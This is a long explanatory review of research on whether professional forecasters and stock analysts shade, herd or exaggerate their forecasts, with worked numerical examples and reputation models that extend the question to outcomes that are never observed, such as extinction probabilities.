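Broer and Kohlhas found the same pattern in forecasts of American inflation from 1970 to 2020. When an individual raised a forecast by one point, the new forecast was about 0.2 points too high on average. But when the consensus rose by one point, it was still about 1.1 points too low. Both results can hold because averaging can hide a moderate amount of individual overreaction. In the growth example, good news raises the consensus of honest forecasters from 2% to 3% when growth will be 4%, so the consensus is still a point too low.

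In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) distinguished public from private news to find out whether such overreaction is strategic. A forecaster who wants to stand out has a reason to emphasise private information and play down what rivals have also seen, while one who overreacts to news in general will overreact to both.

Suppose the growth example also includes a public bulletin, and that the prior, the bulletin and the private signal are equally precise. The table shows the weight that four forecasters would give to each. The second forecaster wants to stand out, which Gemmi and Valchev represent as minimising the squared error minus half the squared distance from the consensus.

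| Forecaster | Private signal | Public bulletin | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Wants to stand out | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Overreacts to all news | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Thinks the private signal is twice as precise as it is | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Gemmi and Valchev looked for this difference in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using the previous quarter's consensus as the public news. Among people who made the same revision to their growth forecasts, those whose previous forecasts were a point below the consensus ended up forecasting about 0.6 points too low. They had not moved far enough toward the consensus. The result had the same sign for all 15 variables they studied, including inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and it held under stricter treatment of extreme forecasts.

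This is evidence against a general overreaction to news. But the second and fourth rows of the table are identical, so the evidence cannot distinguish a wish to stand out from overconfidence. Gemmi and Valchev acknowledge this and offer two further comparisons.

Gemmi and Valchev examined the Greenbook, a set of forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the officials who set interest rates. The Federal Reserve publishes it only after five years, so the staff have little reason to compete for public attention. Gemmi and Valchev found no general overreaction in the Greenbook and little sign that the staff neglected public information, with government spending as the main exception. They also found significant neglect of the survey consensus in its consumer price forecasts.

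The comparison supports the strategic explanation, but the staff differ from commercial forecasters in more than incentives. They produce one forecast together, and colleagues can correct each other's overconfidence. A single forecast each quarter also gives much less precise estimates than a panel of about 40 people. For growth, Gemmi and Valchev's estimate of how much the staff neglected public information was about 0.2, with a standard error almost as large.

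The other comparison, between two kinds of public information, found that forecasters neglected the previous consensus more than the latest official figure for the variable they were forecasting. A forecaster who wants to stand out would do this, because the consensus is the best guide to what rivals will publish next. But a forecaster who thinks rivals are badly informed might also prefer official data to their opinions.

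If Gemmi and Valchev are right, surveys misrepresent what economists believe. Their fitted model implies that the variance of forecasters' real beliefs about growth is less than half that of their published forecasts. It also implies that exaggeration makes the consensus more accurate, as in a contest. The consensus had an average squared error for growth of 0.78, which would have been 1.14 if everyone had been honest. Both results assume that the whole distortion is strategic. *Biased surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2026), the journal version, reaches the same overall conclusion.

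Broer and Kohlhas argue that overconfidence explains forecasters' errors. They found that forecasters of American inflation overreacted to some public information, such as the previous consensus and recent inflation, but underreacted to other information, such as changes in unemployment and the exchange rate. A simple contest between forecasters would not produce this pattern, because contestants would give their private signals too much weight but have no reason to misuse one public statistic differently from another. Their errors should therefore be unrelated to any public statistic.

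In Broer and Kohlhas's model, forecasters overestimate the accuracy of their own information and think it is better than other people's. They therefore misread public figures that reflect what other people know. They may dismiss such a figure as unreliable, or read too much into a small movement because they expected others to respond less. They underreact or overreact depending on which mistake is larger.

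There is also more direct evidence of overconfidence. Forecasters in the American survey give probabilities for different ranges of inflation, and researchers can use these to work out intervals that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The intervals contained it between 72% and 85% of the time, depending on the method. Forecasters competing to give the best single number would have no obvious reason to understate their uncertainty this way. The evidence that people think they are better informed than others is weaker, because it comes from company managers in New Zealand rather than professional forecasters.

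Gemmi and Valchev find that forecasters neglect the previous consensus, while Broer and Kohlhas find that they overreact to it. These findings seem to contradict each other partly because the two pairs measure different things. Suppose two forecasters predicted inflation of 4% and 6%, for a consensus of 5%. They then revise their forecasts to 4.6% and 5.4%, and inflation turns out to be 4.5%. Their average forecast is too high after a high consensus, which Broer and Kohlhas would count as overreaction. But the forecaster who started at 6% is much further off than the one who started at 4%, and should have moved further toward the consensus. Gemmi and Valchev would count that as neglect.

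Gemmi and Valchev argue that their measure is the right one because it accounts for what each forecaster thought before seeing the consensus. That is a good reason to prefer it for measuring how much weight forecasters give the consensus, but it does not explain why they respond so differently to different public statistics.

Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2025) found that individual forecasters of long-run American inflation overreacted to news but also erred in the same direction for years. They attribute this to overconfidence combined with a persistent bias in each forecaster's expectations. A wish to stand out from the latest consensus would not obviously produce such lasting errors. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, questioned whether many of the reported biases are stable. They found that formulas that predict forecasters'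 errors in past data often perform poorly on later data, so forecasters could not have used them to improve. Patterns that researchers can see only in hindsight are weak evidence that forecasters are acting strategically or irrationally.

Noise could also produce some of the apparent overreaction. If a forecaster mistypes 3% as 4%, both the revision and the error become a point larger, which looks like overreaction to news. Gemmi and Valchev found that the basic evidence of overreaction weakened when they removed more of the extreme forecasts.

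Differing priors are easier to demonstrate. Lakdawala, an economist at Wake Forest University, and his colleagues analysed almost 40 years of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey, which names its participants, and identified the political leanings of 122 economists from donations, voter registrations and work for partisan groups. Republican-leaning economists predicted stronger growth than Democratic-leaning ones when a Republican was president, and this optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Both groups had access to much the same public data. Some economists may have been trying to help their party, but sincere differences in how they think the economy works would have the same effect.

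A 2010 study by Patton and Timmermann, as described by Marinovic and colleagues, found that economists disagree most when forecasting far ahead, where private information is of little use. If disagreement came mainly from private information, they might be expected to disagree least at that range. Patton and Timmermann attribute the pattern to differing beliefs. However, forecasters in Laster and colleagues' contest all have the same information and also spread out more when the outcome is more uncertain, so the pattern does not rule out strategy.

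### Anonymous and named surveys

The obvious way to test for strategic forecasting is to compare anonymous forecasts with named ones. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Philadelphia Fed publishes each forecast with a code number instead of a name. If forecasters were honest there and strategic in named surveys, researchers could measure the distortion from the difference.

Marinovic and colleagues made a simple version of this comparison and found that forecasts were even more spread out in the anonymous survey than in *Business Week*'s named one. They suggest that the anonymous forecasters may have exaggerated even more than the named ones, because their estimates indicate that the named forecasters were exaggerating. Without those estimates, the wider spread would suggest that publishing names makes economists herd. They say the question needs more careful study.

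The spread alone doesn't establish either conclusion, because the two surveys have different participants, who may have different information or trust different models. Researchers would need to compare how errors relate to forecasts in each survey, and preferably follow the same people in both.

Anonymity may also change how much care people take. Marinovic and colleagues quote Croushore, who wrote in 1993 that the Philadelphia survey's anonymity should free economists to report what they believe, but also mentioned the worry that they may be less accurate if nobody holds them accountable. Careless answers would be more spread out than careful ones, even if nobody was being strategic in either survey. In the models, a forecaster without an audience has nothing to gain from one answer over another, so the models don't predict that the forecaster will be honest.

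The biggest problem is that many economists give the same forecast to anonymous and non-anonymous surveys. Preparing a separate forecast takes effort, and they may worry that the organisers of the anonymous survey would notice the difference. The European Central Bank asked participants in its own anonymous survey whether they prepared a new forecast for it. Gemmi and Valchev report that more than 90% in 2008, and more than 80% in 2013, said they submitted their latest existing forecast.

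Any exaggeration in the public forecasts would then carry over into the anonymous survey. Gemmi and Valchev use this to explain why Bordalo and colleagues found similar overreaction in the anonymous Philadelphia survey and the named Blue Chip survey. The explanation is plausible, but overconfident forecasters would also behave the same way in both surveys, so the similarity favours neither exaggeration nor overconfidence.

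Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of survey differ. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, tested Lamont's finding about experience on the Philadelphia survey and got results that contradicted it. He suggested that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain both sets of results. If that difference is anonymity, experienced economists were bold in *Business Week* because their names were attached, which would be good evidence of strategy. But many of them would have to give different answers to the two surveys, and most of the European participants said they did not do this. The contradiction might instead reflect different participants, for example if the Philadelphia survey had fewer economists whose firms were named after them.

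Marinovic and colleagues suggest matching individual forecasters across the surveys, now that researchers can obtain the list of participants in the Philadelphia survey. If the same economist regularly gave bolder forecasts under their own name than anonymously, differences in information, ability or confidence could not easily explain the gap.

*Peer Effects in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Dräger, Gründler and Potrafke, 2025) reports a survey experiment with experts in 135 countries, in which information about their peers had sizable effects on the experts' expectations. Experts therefore respond to one another, but they may do so because they think their peers know something they don't, as in an information cascade.

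Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, describe an experiment that could reveal more about motives, using financial experts who forecast German growth in a monthly survey by the research institute ZEW. The researchers tell a randomly chosen group of these experts what share of participants gave a lower forecast than theirs in the previous survey. Experts who learn that their forecasts were far above the others may move toward the crowd either to learn from it or to avoid looking foolish, so such a move would be hard to interpret. A move away from the crowd would be more informative, because experts who choose more distinctive numbers after learning that they are in the middle are unlikely to be responding to new information about the German economy.

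## Do stock analysts herd, and what does it do to their careers?

Stock analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and advise clients to buy, hold or sell the shares. Databases such as the Institutional Brokers Estimate System (I/B/E/S) record who made each forecast, when, and for which employer, and companies soon report what they earned. Researchers can therefore track both an analyst's errors and their career. They have found that analysts' earnings forecasts mostly stray too far from the consensus, while analysts seem to herd in their recommendations. Young analysts who make bold forecasts are more likely to disappear from the records, though some leave for better jobs.

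### Who loses a job?

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs for straying from the consensus. Accordingly, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often. Scharfstein and Stein's model of shared blame would lead us to expect this of people whose reputations are still unsettled.

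In *Navigating Wall Street*, Cen, Ornthanalai and Schiller (2017) repeated the accuracy analysis for 2007 to 2013. In a typical year, about 18% of analysts stopped appearing in I/B/E/S. The least accurate 5% were 3.6 percentage points more likely to do so than everyone else, close to the 3.8 points that Hong and colleagues found.

Both figures count every disappearance, whatever its cause. Hong and colleagues considered it a remote possibility that an analyst had left for something better, such as managing a mutual fund. Cen and colleagues checked by looking up the leavers on LinkedIn and similar websites. Of the 1,825 whose next job they could identify, 32% had gone to hedge funds, mutual funds and other investors, a move many analysts regard as a step up. Those who did had been at least as accurate as the analysts who stayed. The true share may be lower, because people with successful careers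 are probably easier to find online. If none of the untraced leavers took such jobs, the share would be 18%.

Analysts who moved to investment firms were much more junior than average, and bolder analysts were more likely to move than to stay. This complicates the finding about boldness, because a researcher who treated every exit as a dismissal could mistake the promotion of bold young analysts for punishment. The problem is probably smaller in the data from before 2000, when investment firms offered fewer such jobs.

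In the master's dissertation *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (2015), which covers about 18,500 analysts from 1983 to 2013, Marcelino also found that bold analysts and young analysts were more likely to leave. The link between boldness and leaving weakened after 2003, by which time American regulators had tightened the rules on analysts' conflicts of interest. Marcelino credits the new rules, but a rise in voluntary departures would also have weakened the link.

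### Rewards for optimism

Moves between brokerage firms are easier to interpret, because some firms clearly pay better and have more prestige than others. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik tracked such moves among some 12,000 analysts at about 600 firms between 1983 and 2000. They defined each year's top firms as the ten with the most winners in a magazine's poll of money managers. To measure accuracy, they ranked the analysts who forecast the same company's earnings, scored them from 100 for the smallest error to 0 for the largest, and averaged each analyst's scores.

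Among analysts with at least three years' experience, about 8% of those at top firms moved to lower-ranked firms each year, and between 2% and 3% of those elsewhere moved to top firms. The table shows how much these chances differed, in percentage points, for analysts at the extremes. The figures for optimism compare analysts of similar accuracy.

| Analysts | Chance of moving down | Chance of moving up |
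|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | +4.8 | −1.4 |
| Most accurate tenth | −2.5 (not significant) | +1.1 |
| Most optimistic tenth | −3.2 | +2.5 |
| Least optimistic tenth | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.3 (not significant) |

The least accurate analysts were 62% more likely to move down, and the most accurate were 52% more likely to move up. Those who most often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Optimism raised an analyst's chances of promotion more than accuracy did. Hong and Kubik suggest that firms valued optimists because they helped to sell shares, which brought in trading commissions and business from the companies concerned.

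Employers did not reward boldness in general, since pessimists gained nothing by differing with the consensus. Differing did not significantly hurt their careers either, but these analysts all had some experience, and Hong and colleagues had found the penalty among beginners.

Only accuracy relative to other analysts counted. When Hong and Kubik measured absolute accuracy instead, they found no significant relationship with job moves in either direction. An analyst who was badly wrong about a company was apparently safe if everyone else was too. Being judged against other analysts gives an analyst a reason to stay close to the consensus, but it also makes the work more like a forecasting contest, where there is a reason to depart from it.

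A poor record raised the chance of moving down for ordinary analysts but not for the well-known analysts who had won the magazine's poll. Poor accuracy also seemed to matter less for analysts who covered companies their employer had helped take public, and less in 1996–2000 than before, though both differences are only weakly significant. Hong and Kubik also say that optimism mattered more during the late-1990s boom, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change.

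Analysts can please a company and still make accurate final forecasts. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, found that some analysts started the year too optimistic and became too pessimistic shortly before the company reported, which can let the company announce that it has beaten expectations. These analysts were less likely than other analysts to be fired, and their forecasts were more accurate, perhaps because managers told them more. The data predate a 2000 rule that stopped American companies from giving selected analysts information early.

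### How often do forecasts overshoot?

None of this shows whether analysts publish what they believe. Inexperienced analysts may stay near the consensus because they lack private information. To find out, researchers have to compare forecasts with the earnings that companies later reported.

In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) devised a simple test of whether analysts shade their forecasts toward the consensus or exaggerate their differences from it. An honest forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low, whether it lies above or below the consensus. If analysts exaggerate, forecasts above the consensus will usually be too high and those below it too low. If analysts shade, forecasts above the consensus will usually be too low and those below it too high.

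The test calculates the share of forecasts above the consensus that overshoot, does the same for forecasts below it, and averages the two shares. The growth example illustrates the scale of this average, assuming that the prior and signals are equally precise and that the prior stands in for the consensus.

| What forecasters do | Weight on the signal | Share of forecasts that overshoot |
|---|---|---|
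| Shade | 0.25 | 35% |
| Report honestly | 0.50 | 50% |
| Compete in a contest | 0.62 | 57% |
| Publish the raw signal | 1.00 | 75% |

Averaging the two shares protects the test against surprises that affect all companies. If analysts are honest but an unexpected recession cuts every company's earnings, 70% of the forecasts above the consensus might be too high and 30% of those below it too low, which still averages 50%. General optimism cancels out in the same way, and so does a difference between what analysts mean by earnings and what companies report. When analysts do exaggerate, such shocks pull the average toward 50%, so the test is more likely to miss exaggeration than to detect it falsely.

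Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to American forecasts from 1989 to 2001 and found strong exaggeration. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) applied it to German forecasts from 1994 to 2005 and found that about 60% overshot. In the growth example, this would mean publishing about 3.3% when the honest forecast is 3%. Even forecasts for companies on the Neuer Markt, Germany's exchange for young technology firms, overshot during the boom around 2000, when many people blamed analysts for following one another.

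Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, used a similar measure on nearly 1.4 million quarterly forecasts by 5,306 American analysts between 1985 and 2001. Overall, 50.6% overshot, close to the 50% expected of honest forecasts, but the rate was 67.4% for forecasts above the consensus and 41.2% for those below it. Only about a third of the forecasts were above the consensus, so they counted for less in the total. Giving both groups equal weight, as Bernhardt and colleagues do, raises the overall figure to about 54%.

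Optimism could explain much of that difference, because an analyst who adds a few cents to every forecast will overshoot more often when above the consensus and less often when below it. It would not explain how errors grew with distance from the consensus. For each extra dollar that a forecast lay above the consensus, it was about 75 cents further above actual earnings. For each extra dollar below the consensus, it was about 14 cents too high, so analysts with bad news had not cut their forecasts enough. Analysts seem to have exaggerated good news and understated bad news, and did both more when their employer later handled share issues for the company. This fits the rewards for optimism that Hong and Kubik found.

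### Strategy or overconfidence?

Chen and Jiang also tried to find out whether analysts exaggerate on purpose. They measured ability by how often an analyst's forecast would move the consensus in the right direction. Exaggeration does not affect this measure, because a forecaster with a signal of 4% and a prior of 2% moves the consensus upward whether the published number is 2.5% or 4%. Analysts exaggerated more if they had lower ability or a better past record, holding the other factor constant.

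Chen and Jiang expected overconfidence to produce only the second result. Analysts who have been lucky may become too sure of themselves, but an ability they don't know they have should not make them exaggerate less. Chen and Jiang concluded that incentives mattered more than overconfidence, because good analysts have longer careers ahead of them and more to lose from large errors.

The argument has a gap, because less able analysts could exaggerate more without any strategy. If analysts know nothing about their own ability, they might all sincerely give their signals half the weight, which is too much for those whose signals should get a quarter and too little for those whose signals should get three quarters. Two other results are harder to explain this way. Analysts exaggerated more about heavily traded shares, on which a striking forecast can earn their firm more commission, and less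 just before the company reported, when people would be more likely to remember a mistake.

### Claims of widespread herding

Other researchers, using similar data, concluded that analysts herd. Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, studied forecasts for American, European, British and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004 and reported pronounced herding, especially in the early 1990s and during the internet boom. Their evidence was that forecasts were much closer to one another than to actual earnings. According to Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, the squared error was about five times the squared spread, whereas the two should be about equal if forecasters are independent.

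As with economic forecasters, honest forecasts based on weak private signals would produce the same pattern. Analysts could produce a ratio of five without herding if those signals deserved only a fifth of the weight. Guedj and Bouchaud found that analysts' year-ahead forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that earnings would not change, so the signals may well have been that weak.

*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* makes a stronger case, using mergers between brokerage firms. When two merging firms each have an analyst covering the same company, the new firm usually needs only one, so the number of forecasters falls for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. In the study's theory, this drop makes forecasts spread out if analysts want to match one another and bunch together if they want to differ. The study found strong evidence that they want to match.

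This conflicts with the overshooting results, and nobody has fully reconciled the two, though they measure different things. Analysts could want to agree with colleagues and still overshoot on balance, if overconfidence or the wish to attract attention has a stronger effect. The merger study also relies on a particular theory of how the spread of forecasts changes with the number of analysts, whereas the overshooting test needs only the outcomes.

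Averages can also hide differences between analysts. Gualdi and De Martino cite an unpublished estimate from 2006 that around 75% of analysts tended to herd and about 10% did the opposite. In *Classifying Forecasts*, Drake, Moon and Warren used machine learning to sort forecast revisions into five types, including "herder" and "contrarian". The consensus was more accurate when it contained a greater variety of types.

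### Why recommendations are different

Studies of buy and sell recommendations mostly point toward herding. According to Naujoks and colleagues, Welch found in 2000 that analysts' changes of recommendation were related to the consensus and to the next two analysts' changes. But analysts may have been reacting to the same news, so Jegadeesh and Kim looked at share prices. Prices moved more when an analyst moved away from the consensus than when one moved toward it, as would be expected if investors suspected that analysts who join the majority are partly following it. Jegadeesh and Kim also concluded that analysts herd.

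Several differences between earnings forecasts and recommendations could explain this. A forecast can be any number, but a recommendation has only a few possible values, which makes an information cascade more likely. An analyst who is slightly less enthusiastic than the others will still say "buy", so later analysts will not learn of the doubt. Hong and Kubik also note that analysts can express their views more precisely through earnings forecasts.

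Companies also report earnings on a known date, which shows whose forecast was closest. A "buy" recommendation usually has no such date, so the analyst can say that the market has yet to recognise the company's value. Without a clear winner, analysts gain less from standing apart, and clients have to judge them more by how reasonable they sound.

Finally, many analysts have the same reason to be positive. Chen and Jiang point out that the herding Welch found was strongest when the consensus was too optimistic. In their own data, analysts shaded earnings forecasts only when the news was bad. Some apparent herding in recommendations may therefore come from a shared wish to please companies and sell shares. These explanations are plausible, but the studies test forecasts and recommendations in such different ways that the methods could explain part of the contrast.

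### Are bold analysts better?

*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate in the past, had more experience or worked for a large firm, and less likely if they followed many industries. Bold forecasts were also more accurate. This agrees with the theory that boldness can be a sign of ability, but does not show that analysts were honest.

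Clement and Tse called a forecast bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both. If an analyst had forecast earnings of $2.10 a share and the consensus was $2.00, a new forecast of $2.15 or $1.95 would be bold, and one of $2.05 would count as herding. An analyst with good new information will often make forecasts that are bold in this sense without exaggerating. An analyst who does exaggerate can still be more accurate than the consensus. In the growth example, the forecaster who believes 3% and publishes 3.24% has an expected squared error of 0.56, compared with 1.5 for someone who repeats the public's 2%.

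Chen and Jiang found that abler analysts stood further from the consensus but exaggerated less. They therefore argue that researchers should not measure herding by distance from the consensus, the measure many earlier studies used.

A correct call on a rare event is much weaker evidence of skill. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang used a model, laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists to show that people who correctly predict extreme events can be worse forecasters overall. This is because poor judges make extreme predictions more often, so they are more likely to have made one when something extreme happens.

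Suppose growth averages 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Careful forecasters have signals three times as precise as this prior and honestly report their best estimates. Reckless forecasters have signals a third as precise as the prior and publish them unadjusted. One year, growth reaches 4.2%.

| | Careful forecasters | Reckless forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having forecast at least 4% that year | 21% | 55% |
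| Share of all years in which they forecast at least 4% | 1% | 16% |
| Average squared error over all years | 0.25 | 3 |

If the two kinds of forecaster are equally common, 72% of those who predicted the boom are reckless. Growth exceeds 4% in only about 2% of years, so most of their dramatic forecasts are false alarms. An employer who hired people for one famous success would mostly choose the worse forecasters, but could easily avoid them by looking at all their forecasts.

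### Career stage and uncertainty

The most consistent finding about careers is that analysts move further from the consensus as they gain experience. Hong and colleagues found this in the United States, as did Clement and Tse. *Forecast Dispersion and the Price Impact of Macroeconomic News*, a study of forecasts for 25 American economic indicators, also found that inexperienced forecasters lean more on public information. Naujoks and colleagues, however, found no relationship between experience and exaggeration in Germany.

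Young analysts who stay near the consensus are not necessarily shading their forecasts toward it. Chen and Jiang measured forecast errors instead of distance from the consensus, and found that analysts weighted their information more correctly early in their careers. Younger analysts may therefore be more honest than older ones rather than more conformist. If so, the threat of losing their jobs discourages analysts from exaggerating, and they exaggerate more once a single mistake can do them less harm.

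*Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) finds that analysts herd strongly after moving to a new employer, with no significant effect on their accuracy overall. An honest analyst who began shading forecasts toward the consensus should become less accurate, but one who had been exaggerating could move toward it without losing accuracy. In the growth example, giving the signal a weight of 0.38 produces the same average error as giving it 0.62. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier evidence of exaggeration, and suggests that insecurity, as well as youth, makes analysts cautious.

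The evidence on uncertainty is less consistent. Chen and Jiang found larger distortions when a company's report was still far off, but Naujoks and colleagues found that the time remaining made no difference. German analysts exaggerated much less about companies that went on to make losses, whose results are often hard to predict. They exaggerated more about companies that many analysts followed, perhaps because they were competing for attention. They exaggerated about as much whether they published early or late, although later analysts had more forecasts to copy.

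All three studies that measured overshooting found that analysts exaggerate on average, but the data in the two American studies end in 2001. The rule against giving selected analysts information early was only a year old then, and the largest investment firms settled with regulators over conflicts of interest two years later. Opportunities for analysts to leave for investment firms have also grown since. Each change could have altered what analysts gain from a bold forecast, so the exaggeration is better established for the 1990s than for today.

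## What happens to these incentives when the outcome is never observed?

Official growth figures and company accounts eventually show whose forecasts were wrong, and most of the incentives to shade or exaggerate depend on that. If nobody will ever learn the outcome, an audience can judge an expert only by how plausible the forecast sounds. Marinovic and colleagues conclude that forecasters who cared only about their reputation would then always report the prior, to hide the noise in their private information. But experts who know their own ability may exaggerate instead, and some experts care about the truth or about what people do with their forecasts.

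### An example with two outcomes

Suppose experts have to say whether an event will happen, and the audience thinks it 40% likely. Half of the experts are good, with private signals that are right 90% of the time. The other half are guessing, with signals that are right 50% of the time. No expert knows which kind they are. An expert's reputation is the audience's probability that the expert is good. It starts at 0.50, and the audience expects everyone to report their signals honestly.

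If the audience will learn the outcome, a correct report raises the expert's reputation to 0.64 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.17. An expert with a "yes" signal believes the event has a 61% chance. Saying "yes" therefore leads to an average reputation of 0.61 × 0.64 + 0.39 × 0.17, or 0.46. Saying "no" leads to 0.39 × 0.64 + 0.61 × 0.17, or 0.35, so the expert does better by reporting the signal honestly.

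An audience that never learns the outcome can judge an expert's answer only by how often good experts and guessers give that answer. Imagine 100 good experts and 100 guessers, each answering a separate question of this sort. On average, 42 of the good experts and 50 of the guessers receive a "yes" signal. Good experts therefore account for 42 of the 92 "yes" reports, or 46%, and for 58 of the 108 "no" reports, or 54%. They say "no" more often than guessers because "no" is more often the right answer.

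| Situation | Reputation from saying "yes" | Reputation from saying "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Audience will learn the outcome, expert has a "yes" signal | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Audience will learn the outcome, expert has a "no" signal | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Audience will never learn the outcome, either signal | 0.46 | 0.54 |

An honest "yes" earns 0.46 whether or not the outcome is observed. Lying becomes more attractive when the outcome is never observed, because an expert who says "no" against their own evidence no longer risks being caught.

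The expert's own belief also stops mattering. The last row of the table would be the same for someone almost certain that the event will happen and for someone almost certain that it won't. Ottaviani and Sørensen explain that experts who care about their reputation can convey information if those with different signals rank the available statements differently. Their rankings differ when the outcome will be observed, because an expert with a "yes" signal is more willing to bet on "yes". If the outcome is never observed, they all prefer the same statement.

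A rational audience will notice that everyone says "no" and stop giving credit for it, so reputations stay at 0.50. An expert with a "yes" signal still has no reason to report it, because an audience that believed the report would lower the expert's reputation to 0.46. Experts report honestly only if the prior is exactly 50%, because good experts and guessers then each get "yes" and "no" signals equally often.

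A visible outcome doesn't guarantee honesty either. If the prior is 10%, an expert with a "yes" signal thinks the event is only 21% likely. Even when the audience will learn the outcome, that expert earns an average of 0.26 by saying "yes" and 0.54 by saying "no". Experts of this quality do best by being honest only if the prior is between 30% and 70%. At a prior of 10%, saying "no" earns 0.62 if the outcome will stay hidden, which strengthens the existing temptation to deny an unlikely event.

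A delayed outcome can have the same effect as one that is never observed. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a 1996 model by Brandenburger and Polak in which stock market investors judge a manager's investment decision before anyone knows whether it was right, and managers there also lean toward what investors expect. Experts who forecast the state of the world in 2100 are in a similar position, because employers and journalists will judge them long before then.

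### How much checking is enough?

An audience may have some chance, but no certainty, of learning the outcome. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied this case in a 2006 model of news media that want to seem well informed. According to Hörner and Onuchic, media companies in the model pander to what their audiences already believe, especially when those audiences have few other sources of information.

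For the two-outcome example, the table gives the smallest chance of learning the outcome that would make an expert with a "yes" signal honestly report "yes", assuming that the chance does not depend on the report.

| Audience's prior | Chance of learning the outcome needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 45% | 21% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 35% | 69% |
| 30% | 100% |
| Below 30% | Honesty does not pay even at 100% |

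Experts therefore need the most checking when they contradict a strongly held belief. By the same logic, a newspaper that wants to seem reliable has more freedom to please its readers when it writes about a foreign government's motives than when it forecasts tomorrow's weather.

An audience may also check experts against what it already knows. In Hörner and Onuchic's model of an expert and a quack, the judge never sees the outcome but can reject claims that conflict with a private estimate. They compare this to knowing that Roman numerals had no zero, which is enough to expose some fake historians. Such knowledge can keep an expert honest if it rules out a good share of false claims. It would be much less useful for judging extinction probabilities, because almost nothing the public knows is inconsistent with either 5% or 20%.

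Judging experts against the audience's own opinion can also create a new distortion. In Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes-men", which Ottaviani and Sørensen compare with their own, a boss has private information about the question an employee is investigating. The employee has some idea of what the boss has found and reports something too close to it, even if it differs from what the public believes.

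### Audiences with different priors

Most of these models assume that everyone starts with the same prior. If audiences have different priors, the statement that earns an expert the better reputation can differ too. An audience with a prior of 60% would rate an expert who says "yes" at 0.54 and one who says "no" at 0.46, while an audience with a prior of 40% would reverse those ratings.

Suppose two experts have the same evidence, but one works for the 40% audience and the other for the 60% audience. If neither audience will learn the outcome, the first expert says "no" and the second says "yes". An outsider might conclude that the evidence is mixed, even though the experts disagree only because they want to impress different people.

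The two audiences' beliefs can also diverge. If each trusts its own expert to be honest, the first will lower its probability from 40% to 22%, and the second will raise its probability from 60% to 78%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 56, although neither audience has learned anything about the event. Audiences that understood the incentives would ignore the reports and keep their original probabilities.

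Each audience will also think the expert who agrees with it is more competent, and the difference grows as the audiences' priors move further apart. An audience with a prior of 10% that expects honesty would give an expert a 62% chance of being competent after a "no" and a 26% chance after a "yes". For an audience with a prior of 90%, these figures would be reversed. Experts cannot win both audiences' respect, so they have a reason to please whichever matters more to their careers.

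Hörner and Onuchic cite experiments by Thaler that support parts of this account. People thought news was more likely to come from a truthful source when it suited their politics. When senders gained from seeming truthful, they tailored false reports to their readers' political beliefs. Political loyalty may influence people more than an ordinary difference in priors does, so the experiments do not show how far experts would polarise over a technical question.

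### Why hidden outcomes can reward exaggeration

In Prendergast and Stole's model, managers exaggerate early in their careers, even though the audience never observes how profitable their projects are. Ottaviani and Sørensen say that hiding the outcome isolates the incentive to exaggerate, since forecasters in their own model are cautious because the audience later learns the outcome. This seems to contradict the claim that a hidden outcome makes everyone report the prior.

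The two results differ because Prendergast and Stole's managers know their own ability. In the growth example with equal numbers of able and weak forecasters, able forecasters' signals are three times as precise as the prior, and weak forecasters' signals are a third as precise. Weak forecasters' noisier signals have a standard deviation of 2 points, compared with 1.15 for able forecasters. But weak forecasters who know they are weak give their signals little weight, so their honest forecasts stay closer to the prior than able forecasters' do.

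An extreme signal therefore suggests that a forecaster is weak, while an extreme belief suggests that the forecaster is able. The table shows the probability that an audience should assign to a forecaster being able if it expects honesty and never learns the growth figure.

| Distance from the prior | If the audience is judging a private signal | If the audience is judging the belief of someone who knows their own ability |
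|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 63% | 37% |
| 1 point | 57% | 69% |
| 2 points | 39% | 99% |

Forecasters who do not know their ability want the audience to infer the signal in the first row, so they publish the prior. Those who know their ability exaggerate because they want to seem to hold the belief in the last row. Ottaviani and Sørensen found the same contrast in examples where the audience does learn the outcome. Experts who know their ability exaggerate if the audience expects them to report their belief honestly, but remain conservative if it expects them to report their signal honestly, although abler experts are less conservative.

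People who state a probability of extinction are stating a belief, which makes exaggeration more likely if they know how good their evidence is. But it is hard to see how they would know, because nobody has ever compared an extinction forecast with an outcome, whereas an economist can look back at twenty years of growth forecasts. Some experts may still have a firm opinion of their own ability because they have succeeded at other things, and they would have the same incentive to exaggerate even if that opinion was wrong.

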